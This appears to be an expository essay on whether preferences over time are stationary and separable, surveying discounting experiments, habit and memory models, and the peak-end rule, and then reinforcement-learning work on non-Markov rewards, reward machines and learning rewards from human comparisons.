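Someone who wants her life never to decline prefers three decades worth 4, 6, 9 to three worth 7, 4, 9 when she considers them on their own. If they follow a splendid first decade, decline is unavoidable, so she prefers 7, 4, 9 for its higher total. Her preferences violate both stationarity and separability, but she can be time consistent if she judges her whole life, including past decades, by the same rule at every age. Callender makes a similar point about the person who prefers rags to riches, who can endorse saving for later years at every moment of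 her life. Neither person needs to change her preferences to avoid abandoning her plans.

John Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004), which is about the value of populations rather than one person's preferences, raises a different problem. In one history, a single person lives for eighty years. In another, two people live for forty years each, one after the other. If everyone is equally well off at all times, the two histories look the same at every moment. Anyone who values each moment separately must therefore rank the two histories equally, which leaves out the value of a long life.

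### Writing the past into the event

A defender of separability can reply that these examples describe the events in too little detail. Schwarz suggests in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that if your preferences over a list of items are not separable, the list may have left out something you care about. The wine drinker cares about whether she drank the day before, so each day's entry should include that fact. Suppose wine after a dry day has a reward of 1, wine after a day with wine has a reward of −1, and a day without wine has a reward of 0. If she drinks on days 2, 4 and 5 of a week, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If she skips day 5, the total is 2, so a plain sum now ranks the weeks as she does.

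The same method works for the person who wants her life never to get worse. Each decade can include a record of whether her life has gotten worse so far, and the last decade can get the bonus if her life never has.

However, the new descriptions change what stationarity requires. A tail that begins with "wine after a dry day" cannot follow a day with wine, so we can no longer put every event in front of every tail. The agent has fewer comparisons to make, and Koopmans's proof does not apply directly because it lets any event follow any other.

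The reply can also make stationarity an empty requirement. If every event may include a complete record of the past, two different histories never lead to the same tail, so stationarity rules out no one's preferences, not even the climber's. A defender of the reply therefore has to say which facts about the past belong in an event. Schwarz answers that they are the facts an agent has a basic desire about, such as whether her pleasure stays constant from day to day. But we learn what those desires are partly from her preferences. When she orders vegetables the day after eating fish, we can say either that her preferences are not stationary or that we should have included yesterday's dinner in the description, but neither gives her a reason to order fish.

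## Do people's choices satisfy stationarity?

Many people's choices violate stationarity, though often not in the way economists expected. Most experiments test only the requirement about delay. They check whether people who prefer one of two payments still prefer it when both come later. Fewer experiments test whether an earlier event changes how people rank what follows, or study how people rank whole sequences.

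### Postponing both options

In the standard test, people choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, then choose again with both rewards moved further away. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, cite four studies in which people took the smaller reward when it was near but the larger one when both were distant, and two in which pigeons did the same. These results are direct evidence against stationarity, but the studies did not bring people back to see whether they would also abandon their plans as the rewards came closer.

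Richard Thaler asked people in 1981 how much money in a month, a year or ten years would be as good to them as $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which correspond to annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. At a constant rate, someone who wants $20 after a month would want about $474 after a year.

That calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same however many you get. The sum-of-rewards form allows any reward function for money, and some functions fit Thaler's medians with a constant γ. But all of those functions make extra dollars more valuable as people receive more, which is the opposite of what economists usually assume. The reversals are stronger evidence, because with a constant γ no reward function can produce both a preference for $100 today over $110 tomorrow and a preference for $110 in a month and a day over $100 in a month.

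Most of the decline in impatience seems to happen within the first year. Across the studies Frederick and colleagues reviewed, average discount factors rose with the length of the delay. But among studies with average delays of more than a year, the correlation between the two was almost zero (−0.0026).

Daniel Read (2001) found a different explanation for part of the pattern. He measured people's discount rates over a 24-month period and over each of the three 8-month periods that make it up. The rates for the three shorter periods were about equal, as stationarity requires. Yet taken together they implied more discounting than people applied to the 24 months as a whole. No discount function can produce this, because it gives a date two years away the same weight however the two years are divided. A researcher who compares only short and long delays from today could mistake this effect for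 declining impatience.

A few studies found the opposite of declining impatience. Shane Frederick (1999) asked 228 people to imagine a job with good days and bad days. On average, they thought 20 extra good days this year were as valuable as 21 next year or 40 in five years. This implies a discount rate of 5 per cent over one year but 15 per cent a year over five. This may be because people want each year to be better than the last, and think of this more readily when they compare neighbouring years.

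### Asking the same people again

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, designed an experiment that can tell apart people like Ana, Ben and Carla. First-year students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 immediately and various amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. On the same day, they made the same choices with both payments moved four weeks into the future. Four weeks later, when the earlier payment had become immediate, they chose again. (They also answered a version with $10, and chance determined which of their choices the experimenters paid out.)

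This gave Halevy three numbers for each student, each showing how much she needed to be paid to wait a week. If the two numbers from the first day are equal, her preferences are stationary. If her planned choice for week four matches the choice she made when it came, she is time consistent. If she needed the same amount for an immediate payment on both days, she is time invariant. The 117 students in the main experiment divided as follows for the $100 choices:

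| Conditions satisfied | Students | Who behaves like this |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | Someone with a constant discount factor that never changes |
| Only time invariance | 12 (10%) | Ana |
| Only time consistency | 15 (13%) | Ben |
| Only stationarity | 25 (21%) | Carla |
| None | 24 (21%) | Someone who needs a different amount each time |

By this measure, 66 students (56 per cent) had stationary preferences. If we ignore differences of $1, the number rises to 80 (68 per cent).

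Economists usually explain broken plans with Ana's pattern, in which a person is especially impatient about immediate rewards and stays that way. Only 12 students satisfied time invariance alone, and just three of them were more impatient when the earlier payment was immediate. Of the 51 students with non-stationary preferences, 22 were more impatient about immediate payments and 29 were less impatient.

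The averages also suggest that people changed over time. On the first day, students wanted $103.68 to wait a week starting that day and $104.21 to wait a week starting in week four. That difference could easily be chance. When week four arrived, they wanted $104.92 to wait, significantly more than on the first day. Halevy repeated the experiment with 59 students who did not know what the second session would involve. Of the 59, 34 had stationary preferences, and 25 of the 59 were time consistent.

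Some of the Carlas may have run short of money. Of the 25 students in the main experiment who took every immediate payment on at least one of the two days, only four were time invariant. Some of the Bens may have doubted at first that the experimenters would pay them later. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* also cites a later study by Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in which a substantial number of people violated time invariance.

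Since the students chose only between single payments, these figures may overstate how many of them had stationary preferences over whole sequences.

### Choices about money and choices about experiences

People can move money through time in a way they can't move experiences. Suppose someone can borrow at 5 per cent a year and has to choose between $100 now and $110 in a month. However much she wants a good dinner tonight, she should take the $110 and borrow the price of the dinner. If people reason like this, their choices reveal the interest rates they face and how much cash they have, but little about how they would rank two dinners. Discounted utility theory assumes that people do reason like this. As Frederick and colleagues describe the theory, a person evaluates an offer by how it changes everything she could consume from then on, but they doubt that people actually recalculate their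 plans this way.

One response is to study effort, which people cannot borrow or save. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found that people were time inconsistent on average when they decided about effort, but time consistent when they decided about money. Halevy thinks the design may explain this difference. People made their plans about effort in a laboratory but revised them online, and the original and revised decisions had different chances of counting. In a replication with equal chances, people changed their plans significantly only at high interest rates.

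This dispute is about time consistency, so it doesn't settle whether preferences over experiences are stationary. Someone who postpones work she had planned to do today could, like Carla, have stationary preferences on both days.

### Habits and memories

The economists who developed the discounted sum recognized that past events can affect later choices. Samuelson wrote in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday would probably affect how he traded off wine against milk today. Koopmans admitted that he could not claim much realism for his independence assumption.

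James Duesenberry proposed in 1952 that people form habits, so that past consumption affects how much they benefit from consuming more. Later models usually summarise past consumption in a single number z, weighted towards recent consumption. The reward for today's consumption then depends on both z and the amount consumed.

For example, let z be 1 if someone drank coffee yesterday and 0 if she didn't, and let her reward today be 2z − 1 if she drinks coffee and 0 if she doesn't. If she had none yesterday, she prefers no coffee today, since coffee would be worth −1. But if two plans both begin with coffee today, she prefers the one with coffee tomorrow, when it will be worth 1, so her preferences are not stationary. With the signs reversed, the same formula describes someone who enjoys wine only if she had none the day before.

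According to Frederick and colleagues, habit models help explain addiction and why total spending responds slowly to economic shocks. This evidence is indirect, because a slow response could have other causes.

Minardi and Savochkin (2019), in *Time for Memorable Consumption*, model a different influence of the past. In their model, a person gets a reward at each date from what happens then, and a further reward M from remembering what happened before. In the notation used so far, the utility of a finite sequence is the sum over its dates t of

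γᵗ [r(xₜ) + M(xₜ₋₁, ..., x0)].

Memories can make a traveller's preferences violate stationarity. Suppose a safari has a reward of 2 and a beach holiday has a reward of 3. A first safari also gives her memories worth 2 in the following year, but a second one straight afterwards adds no new memories. Beach holidays leave no memories, and a year at home has a reward of 0. Let γ = 0.9. If she takes one holiday now and then stays home for a year, the safari is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 and the beach is worth 3, so she prefers the safari.

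If we add a safari to the start of both plans, two safaris and a year at home are worth 2 + 0.9 × (2 + 2) + 0 = 5.6. A safari, a beach holiday and a year at home are worth 2 + 0.9 × (3 + 2) + 0 = 6.5. She now prefers the beach, because she already has the memories that made the safari attractive.

Minardi and Savochkin therefore require stationarity only when the shared first event is neutral, such as a year at home that leaves no memories. Putting that year before both plans multiplies their values by 0.9, so she still prefers the safari. Other events can change her ranking.

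Minardi and Savochkin assume that past events never change how much a person enjoys the present event itself, so their model excludes both habits and the diner who is bored with fish. People with habits usually want to keep their spending steady, while people who value memories may splurge occasionally and enjoy the memory for years. Minardi and Savochkin cite Hai, Krueger and Postlewaite (2015), who found that spending on memorable goods differs sharply from spending on other goods.

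### Saving the best for last

When people choose between whole sequences, they often want things to get better over time, even though a person who discounts should want good things early. Gretchen Chapman (2000) gave people a choice between headaches that gradually eased and ones that gradually worsened, with the same total pain. Whether the sequence lasted an hour or twenty years, between 82 and 92 per cent preferred the headaches that eased.

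Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between dinner at a fancy French restaurant and dinner at a local Greek one. Of the 82 who preferred the French dinner, 80 per cent wanted it in one month rather than two. But when they had to schedule both dinners, one in each month, 57 per cent put the Greek dinner first. So at least 37 per cent made both choices, which no discounted sum allows, because if a good dinner counts for more in the first month than in the second, the better dinner should come first.

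The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. Most people eat at home on most nights, so this question described nearly the same two futures as the question about a single French dinner. The students' answers depended on whether the wording drew their attention to the sequence. This is a problem for any theory that starts from a person's ranking of sequences, because some people's rankings may change with how we describe the options.

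People can prefer things to improve over time without violating stationarity. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with former colleagues they liked.

| Timing of the two visits | Aunt first | Friends first |
|---|---|---|
| This weekend and next weekend | 43 | 5 |
| In 26 weeks and in 27 weeks | 40 | 8 |
| This weekend and in 26 weeks | 25 | 23 |

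The first two rows come close to a direct test of stationarity, since the only change is that 26 weeks pass before either visit. At least 35 of the 48 visitors put the aunt first both times, as stationarity requires.

The answers in the third row are a problem for the sum. If someone always wants to see the aunt first when the visits are a week apart, each weekend must have more weight than the one before. A weekend half a year away must then have more weight than this one, so the same person should again choose to see the aunt first. But 23 visitors put their friends first, and at least ten of them had put the aunt first in both of the other questions.

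People also like to spread out their pleasures. Frederick and colleagues report another question from Loewenstein and Prelec, about how to spend five Saturday nights. Given one fancy French dinner and four nights at home, 89 per cent preferred to have the dinner on the third Saturday rather than the first. When both options also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, only 51 per cent preferred the third, so adding the lobster dinner must have changed the choice of at least 38 per cent.

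In a discounted sum, the lobster adds the same amount to both plans and cannot change their ranking, so people's choices here violate separability. They don't directly violate stationarity, because the shared dinner comes last and the plans differ on the first weekend.

### The peak and the end

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested how people evaluate painful experiences they have had. In the shorter trial, 32 male students put one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the longer trial, they put the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds and then kept it there for 30 more while the temperature rose to about 15 °C. Most found the last 30 seconds still painful but clearly less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

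The students recorded their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Seventeen of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra 30 seconds chose the longer trial, compared with five of the other 11. In a replication without the recording device, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by the peak-end rule. People judge an episode mainly by the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and they largely ignore how long it lasted. If we take the discomfort at 60 seconds as the peak, the short trial scores about 8.4. The long trial has a peak of about 8.3 and ends at about 5.7, so it scores 7.0 and seems less unpleasant, although it contains more pain. The same pattern appeared in patients' memories of colonoscopies, which lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Duration had no significant effect on how bad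 patients later thought the procedure was.

Both cold-water trials begin with the same 60 seconds. If the 22 students had stationary preferences, they would also prefer 30 seconds of slightly warmer, still painful water to 30 seconds with a dry hand, if either were to start now. The researchers did not ask them this, but it seems unlikely that many would.

The peak-end rule violates stationarity for pleasures too. Suppose someone values a sequence by the average of its highest value and its last value. She prefers (9, 3) to (5, 5), because the first is worth (9 + 3)/2 = 6 and the second is worth 5. If both follow a first event with a value of 10, the results are

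(10, 9, 3): (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5

(10, 5, 5): (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5

She now prefers the sequence with the 5s because the shared 10 has replaced the 9 as the peak, so only the endings matter. Unlike the climber's rule, the peak-end rule can reverse a preference.

### Mistakes or real preferences?

Kahneman and colleagues conclude that choosing the longer trial was a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and one muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The researchers also doubt that anyone who had already spent 60 seconds in the water would choose another 30 seconds over a dry towel. They think the students chose the trial they remembered as less unpleasant and didn't mean to accept more pain in exchange for a better memory.

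Frederick and colleagues say that people who make the dinner choices, by contrast, don't think they have made a mistake even when someone points out the pattern, and that they probably haven't. Nothing is obviously wrong with moving a French dinner to an earlier weekend because a lobster dinner is coming up.

People also stick to some choices that look like financial errors. George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman (1991) asked people to choose between a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years and one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. The researchers explained that a person with the falling salary who saved and invested properly could spend more every year, but people still preferred the rising one. This might be a real preference for improvement or a sensible precaution by people who doubt they would save.

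Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) proposed axioms that would justify treating the value of an episode as a sum of the utilities of its moments, as Frederick and colleagues note. On this view, extra pain makes an episode worse even if the person remembers it more fondly, so the students' choices don't show what was better for them.

This view raises a practical question for doctors, who could sometimes make a procedure seem less bad by adding a milder but unnecessary period of pain at the end. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, considers whether they should. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma.

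Even a strict sum of experiences could favour the longer procedure if remembering the procedure is also unpleasant. If we add up discomfort second by second, thirty extra seconds at a discomfort of 6 add 180 to the total. The longer procedure still has the lower total if its milder ending later spares the patient more than three minutes of unpleasant memories at a discomfort of 1.

Adding up experiences is also compatible with many violations of stationarity. Someone who cares only about her total pleasure has stationary preferences over streams of pleasure, but her preferences over dinners can violate stationarity, because how much she enjoys fish tomorrow may depend on whether she eats it tonight.

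## Can a richer description of the state restore the sum?

Recall that, as Bowling and colleagues observe, any utility function over finite histories becomes a sum if the reward for each event is the change in utility it causes. If t is the new event and h is the history before it, then

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

Suppose the utility is u0 before anything happens and u1, u2 and u3 after the first, second and third events. The rewards are u1 − u0, u2 − u1 and u3 − u2, and their sum is u3 − u0 because the other terms cancel. Since u0 is the same for every history, the totals rank histories, and lotteries over them, as u does.

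This repairs the climber's rule, which violates stationarity because a high first mountain can make the later ones irrelevant. Suppose she climbs mountains with values of 4, 2 and 7. The highest value so far is 4, 4 and then 7, so her rewards are 4, 0 and 3, which add up to 7. This also works for the peak-end rule. If someone experiences a 9 and then a 3, the average of the peak and the latest value goes from 9 to 6, so the rewards are 9 and −3.

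We therefore learn nothing about an agent's preferences from the claim that she maximises a sum of rewards unless we limit what the rewards may depend on.

### How much of the past to keep

The climber only needs to remember m, the value of the highest mountain she has climbed so far, which starts at 0. Her reward for climbing a mountain of value v is v − m if that is positive and 0 otherwise. This reward is Markov if we add m to the description of her current state, which computer scientists call state augmentation.

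As with the wine drinker, the fuller description only changes which tails stationarity compares. The climber's original preferences are still not stationary.

Pitis gives a general method for deciding what to record. The method merges two histories that end in the same state if the agent would rank all plans from then on the same way after either one. Each merged group becomes a new state. For the climber, "4 then 2" and "2 then 4" belong in the same group if they end in the same place. For the diner who likes variety, all histories with the same dinner last night belong in the same group.

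By construction, the ranking of plans from a new state doesn't depend on what came before, which is the assumption Pitis needs alongside his axioms. But his formula still allows the multiplier to vary from one event to the next. For the agent described earlier, a thrilling day halves the value of everything later, while any other day multiplies it by 0.9. She ranks tails the same way after every event, so merging adds nothing to her state. A constant discount factor still doesn't fit. To give her a plain sum, we need to record the product of all the multipliers so far and scale each reward by it. A pleasant day with a reward of 1 then counts for 0.5 after one thrilling day.

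Adding a record of the past to the state can greatly increase the number of states. Suppose a survey robot's utility depends on which of 10 sites it has visited. Each site is either visited or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records. A grid of 100 cells then has up to 102,400 states instead of 100. If the order of the first visits matters too, there are 9,864,101 possible records. An algorithm that learns about each state separately has to learn about the same cell again for every record.

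Sometimes no finite set of possible records is enough. If it matters whether a robot has taken more parcels from one shelf than from another, the robot must record the difference, which could be any whole number. Pitis warns that the merged states can be uncountable (too many to put in an endless list) even when the original set of states is finite. This requires infinitely many possible actions, because finitely many states and actions produce only a countable set of finite histories.

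### Discounting and endless sequences

If the agent discounts, we also have to undo the discount. Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, so the reward must be the change in utility divided by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the weight at step 50 is about 0.00515, so an improvement of 3 in the climber's record at that step would need a reward of about 582, which is about 194 times as large. Because this scale depends on the step, the state must include the date as well.

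Leaving out this correction changes what the climber wants. With γ = 0.9, an improvement of 5 three steps from now is worth 5 × 0.729 ≈ 3.6 today. If she can climb only one mountain, she will choose an improvement of 4 today instead, although she was supposed to care only about height.

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Utility versus Reward function* examines a harder case, in which utility depends on the state of the whole world and the agent sees only part of it. He fixes a default policy and, at each step, calculates the expected utility if the agent follows that policy from then on. The reward for each step is the change in this expectation. For example, if an observation raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward is 0.3. When the agent knows how many steps it will take, the expected total of these rewards differs from expected utility only by a constant, so maximizing either leads to the same choices.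 We can also convert rewards into a utility by adding them up.

For endless sequences, Armstrong proves that every bounded, discounted reward function has an equivalent bounded utility function, but the converse can fail. Suppose an agent can choose a or b at each step, and its utility is 1 if it chooses a forever and 0 if it ever chooses b. If the default policy is to choose b, the expected utility under this policy is 0 whatever the agent has done so far, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to choose a.

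We can restore the sum in this example by making "always a" the default. The expected utility then starts at 1 and drops to 0 at the first b. Dividing that drop by the discount γᵗ gives a penalty of 1/γᵗ for a first b at step t, which grows without limit as t increases. Bounded rewards can't represent this utility function. They give almost the same discounted total to two sequences that differ only after step 1,000, so a late b would barely lower the total, but it should lower it as much as a b today.

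Other bounded utilities have the same problem. If choosing a at step t adds 1/t² to utility, the total stays below 1.65. But with γ = 0.9, the reward for a must be about 3.8 at step 100 and about 35,000 at step 200. Armstrong proves that some bounded utilities require unbounded rewards for any discount factor below 1.

These equivalences also assume that the agent calculates all its probabilities perfectly. Armstrong suggests that, in practice, utilities are most useful when we know which outcomes are ideal, and rewards when we know which moves are good.

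### Coffee on request

A designer usually wants to describe the relevant history briefly, without listing every record by hand. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) considers a robot that should deliver coffee only when someone has asked for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) points out that if the robot is rewarded for delivering coffee but has no record of requests, it may learn to make coffee all the time or never, depending on the penalty for making it and how often people ask. Suppose people want coffee 60 per cent of the time, a wanted coffee adds 1 to the reward, and making any coffee subtracts 0.5. If the robot cannot tell whether anyone has asked, its average reward is 0.1 if it always makes coffee and 0 if it never does. With a record of requests, it can average 0.3.

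Bacchus and colleagues let the designer attach rewards to sentences about the past, written in a temporal logic with symbols for words such as "previously" and "since". One such sentence is "coffee arrives now, someone asked for it earlier, and none has arrived since that request". Their algorithm works out what must have been true one step earlier for the sentence to be true now. In this example, a request must have been outstanding. That was true if someone had just asked, or if a request was already outstanding and no coffee had arrived. The algorithm therefore needs to add only one yes-or-no entry to the state, which records whether a request is outstanding.

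A designer can also reward speed by giving the robot 1 for delivering within one step of a request, another 1 for delivering within two steps and another 1 for delivering within three. The robot then gets a total of 3 if it delivers in one step, 2 if it takes two steps and 1 if it takes three. The state must include the number of steps since the request, up to three.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, draw the record as a small diagram instead. A reward machine has a finite set of states of its own, a starting state, and rules that determine its next state and the reward from what has just happened. In their example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

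| Machine state | What happens | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee (start) | Robot picks up coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee (start) | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

If anything else happens, the machine stays in the same state and the reward is 0. Suppose the robot walks through the office, fetches coffee and comes back. Its first visit to the office earns 0 because the machine is still in the "no coffee" state, and its second earns 1. The reward depends on history if the state is only the robot's position, but it is Markov if the state also includes the machine state. In a building of 100 cells, this only doubles the number of states before the task ends.

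Toro Icarte and colleagues also give the learning algorithm the machine's rules. From a single move, the algorithm can calculate the reward it would have received in each of the other machine states, so it doesn't have to repeat the move with and without coffee. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) trains one value function on the combined state, whereas earlier methods typically learned a separate one for each machine state.

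A reward machine has finite memory, so it can distinguish only histories that can be told apart with regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetition. It can represent the climber's rule if there are finitely many heights, since it can have one state for each. But it would need infinitely many states to represent a reward that depends on how many times the robot has visited a room, if that count has no upper limit.

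More recent work extends the machine's memory. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a list in which only the latest entry is accessible. With a stack, a designer can reward a robot for retracing a route of any length in reverse. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds variables, which the machine can use to count. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) allows rewards to be random, which an ordinary reward machine doesn't.

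Someone still has to decide what the machine should record. *RM-VLM* (2026) uses task descriptions in ordinary language to build reward machines. Alternatively, the agent can keep the record in its own memory, which it then has to learn to use. To study this, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) compares tasks by whether their rewards reinforce the steps an agent needs to remember. If the agent can always observe the correct machine state, the problem becomes Markov and the agent no longer needs to remember those steps.

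### Rewards that wear out

Satiation is a case where the number of past events matters. Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues, in *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards* (2023), multiply the reward for a state by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, each time the agent visits it. After n visits, the reward for the next one is

λⁿ r(s).

Suppose the initial reward is 8 for an ice cream cone and 6 for a slice of cake, and λ is 0.5 for both. The agent at first prefers a cone to cake, but after eating one cone she prefers cake, because a second cone is worth only 4. Her preferences over desserts are therefore not stationary.

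Moskovitz and colleagues prove that we can't calculate her utility by working backward using only the immediate reward and the value of the tail. For example, a tail consisting of one cone has the same value as a tail consisting of another dessert worth 8. But if we put a cone in front of each, the value of the first tail falls to 4 and the value of the second stays at 8 (before discounting), so we need to know more about a tail than its value.

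Their solution is to keep one number per state. For each dessert, we calculate the discounted number of times it occurs in the tail, with each repetition counting for λ times as much as the one before. When we add a new dessert at the front, we multiply every number by γ. For the new dessert itself, we also multiply by λ and then add 1. With γ = 0.9, we get:

| Sequence | Number for cones | Number for cake |
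|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0 | 1 |
| Cone, cake | 1 | 0.9 |
| Cone, cone, cake | 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.45 | 0.81 |

Multiplying by the initial rewards gives 8 × 1.45 + 6 × 0.81 = 16.46. Calculating the sum directly gives the same result, 8 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 6 = 16.46. If the agent has already eaten two cones, the initial reward for a cone is 2 instead of 8. So she has to know the current reward for each dessert, but doesn't need to remember when or in what order she ate them.

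In navigation experiments, agents did best when they used the correct λ. Those whose λ was too high stayed too long at a reward that was running out, and those whose λ was too low left too early. The basic formula is a limited model of appetite, though, because the reward never recovers. Under this formula, a cone next summer would be worth as little as one eaten right after the last one.

### Which tasks have no Markov reward?

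What a Markov reward can express depends on what we count as a task. If a task is a single policy that gives a definite action for every state, we can always express it by rewarding the agent 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. But to write that reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), therefore define a task as a ranking of all policies, so that the reward also guides agents that, like the one on the cliff, fail to find the best policy.

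*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: rankings of policies, rankings of sequences, and sets of acceptable policies that should all be equally good and better than the rest. It proves that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, with any direction acceptable, when the state includes only the agent's position.

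Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a green button. It should always press red in one room and green in the other, but either room can be the red one. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both buttons must be optimal choices in each room. Pressing red in both rooms is therefore also optimal, even though it is not acceptable. Adding the last button pressed to the state fixes this, because the robot can then be rewarded for pressing the other one.

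Abel and colleagues also give an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each reward's weight is the expected discounted number of times the agent collects it. Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a standard algorithm can either solve all the inequalities together or prove that they have no solution. They tried this on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other.

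Skalse and Abate consider goals that designers might plausibly have, such as caution about risk. The person from the earlier example, who values a total by its square root, is cautious in this way and prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 0 or 9. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a discounted total equal to the square root of another Markov reward's total on every possible sequence, unless all sequences have the same total. Recording the total so far in the state solves this, because each step's reward can then be the change in that total's square root, corrected for discounting.

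Their other example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". Two buildings might have the same floor plan, but in one a door locks behind anyone who goes through it. A robot that goes through the door violates the instruction in that building but not in the other, so the reward for the same move must differ between the buildings.

Adding a record of the past to the state doesn't help here, because the robot's history up to that point can be identical in both buildings. The state would have to include whether the door locks. If the designer knows a building's layout completely, she can work out which states are traps and penalise the robot for entering them. Skalse and Abate prove that this is always possible in a single known environment, but that no ordinary reward function works in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible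 there. They consider this unsatisfactory because reinforcement learning is often used to give a machine a goal in an environment nobody has fully described.

Replacing Markov rewards with a more flexible formalism also involves compromises. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective and concluded that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. Reward machines and linear temporal logic, for instance, can each express tasks that the other cannot. For Armstrong's agent that must never choose b, the designer can write "always a" in temporal logic and score a policy by the probability that the sentence is true. But a reward machine with finitely many states and actions has bounded rewards, so with γ below 1 it cannot make a very late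 b as bad as an early one. According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), reward machines can express everything linear temporal logic can over finite sequences.

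## When should a designer add up rewards?

Few designers can write a good reward for every event by hand. A common alternative is to learn the rewards from people's choices, usually by assuming that people add them up.

### Learning rewards from comparisons

The designer shows someone two trajectories, which are short stretches of states and actions, such as two clips of a robot walking, and asks which is better. The method assumes that every move has a hidden reward. If the rewards in trajectory A add up to S(A) and those in B add up to S(B), the probability that the person chooses A is

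P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(S(B) − S(A))).

Under this model, the probability that a person chooses A is 50 per cent when the two options have equal total rewards, about 73 per cent when A's total is higher by 1, and about 95 per cent when it is higher by 3. An algorithm then searches for the rewards that make people's recorded choices most probable. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, credit Christiano and colleagues with popularising the model in 2017.

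The formula leaves out everything that happens after the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy show why this matters with the example of a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid quickly and gets a reward of −1 for each step. In trajectory A the robot takes one step to the left, and in trajectory B it takes two steps towards the treasure. The totals are −1 and −2, so the formula predicts that 73 per cent of choices will favour A. Most people would choose B, because they consider how far the robot still has to go. But someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, could sensibly choose A.

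Suppose the robot starts one step from the left edge and five steps from the right edge, where the treasure is.

| Trajectory | Cost so far | Still to go if the edges are walls | Total cost | Still to go if the grid wraps around | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions in a trajectory were. Their model replaces the summed reward with regret, which measures how much the trajectory falls short of the best the robot could have done. When chance plays no part,

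regret = best total from the start − (summed reward + best total from the end).

If the edges are walls, the best total from the start is −5, so A has a regret of −5 − (−7) = 2 and B has a regret of 0. The same formula as before, now favouring lower regret, predicts a choice of B 88 per cent of the time.

In another of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher summed reward because only the second has touched the wall, but the second has the lower regret. The full version of regret also leaves out luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The two models agree when chance plays no part and both trajectories start in the same state and run until the task ends.

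Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. They also proved that, with unlimited comparisons, the regret model lets a designer recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The summed-reward model doesn't guarantee this. If the trajectories in each comparison are equally long, for instance, adding 2 to every reward changes none of the model's predictions, but it can make a robot stay in a maze it would otherwise hurry out of.

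The weakness of regret is the assumption that people know the best policy. Marklund and Van Roy, who reverse its sign and call it cumulative advantage, consider someone who chooses A because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around. If a machine's model includes the walls and treats the person as knowing about them, the machine will infer a large reward on the left. Instead of using regret, Marklund and Van Roy propose adding the person's own estimate of future reward to the summed reward. The algorithm learns these estimates along with the rewards, without assuming that the estimates are correct.

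They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. Only one of them believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The algorithm needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to recover the shared rewards with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both trajectories in a pair ended in the same state, because the estimates of the future then cancel out. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so we can't tell from the experiment whether real people do.

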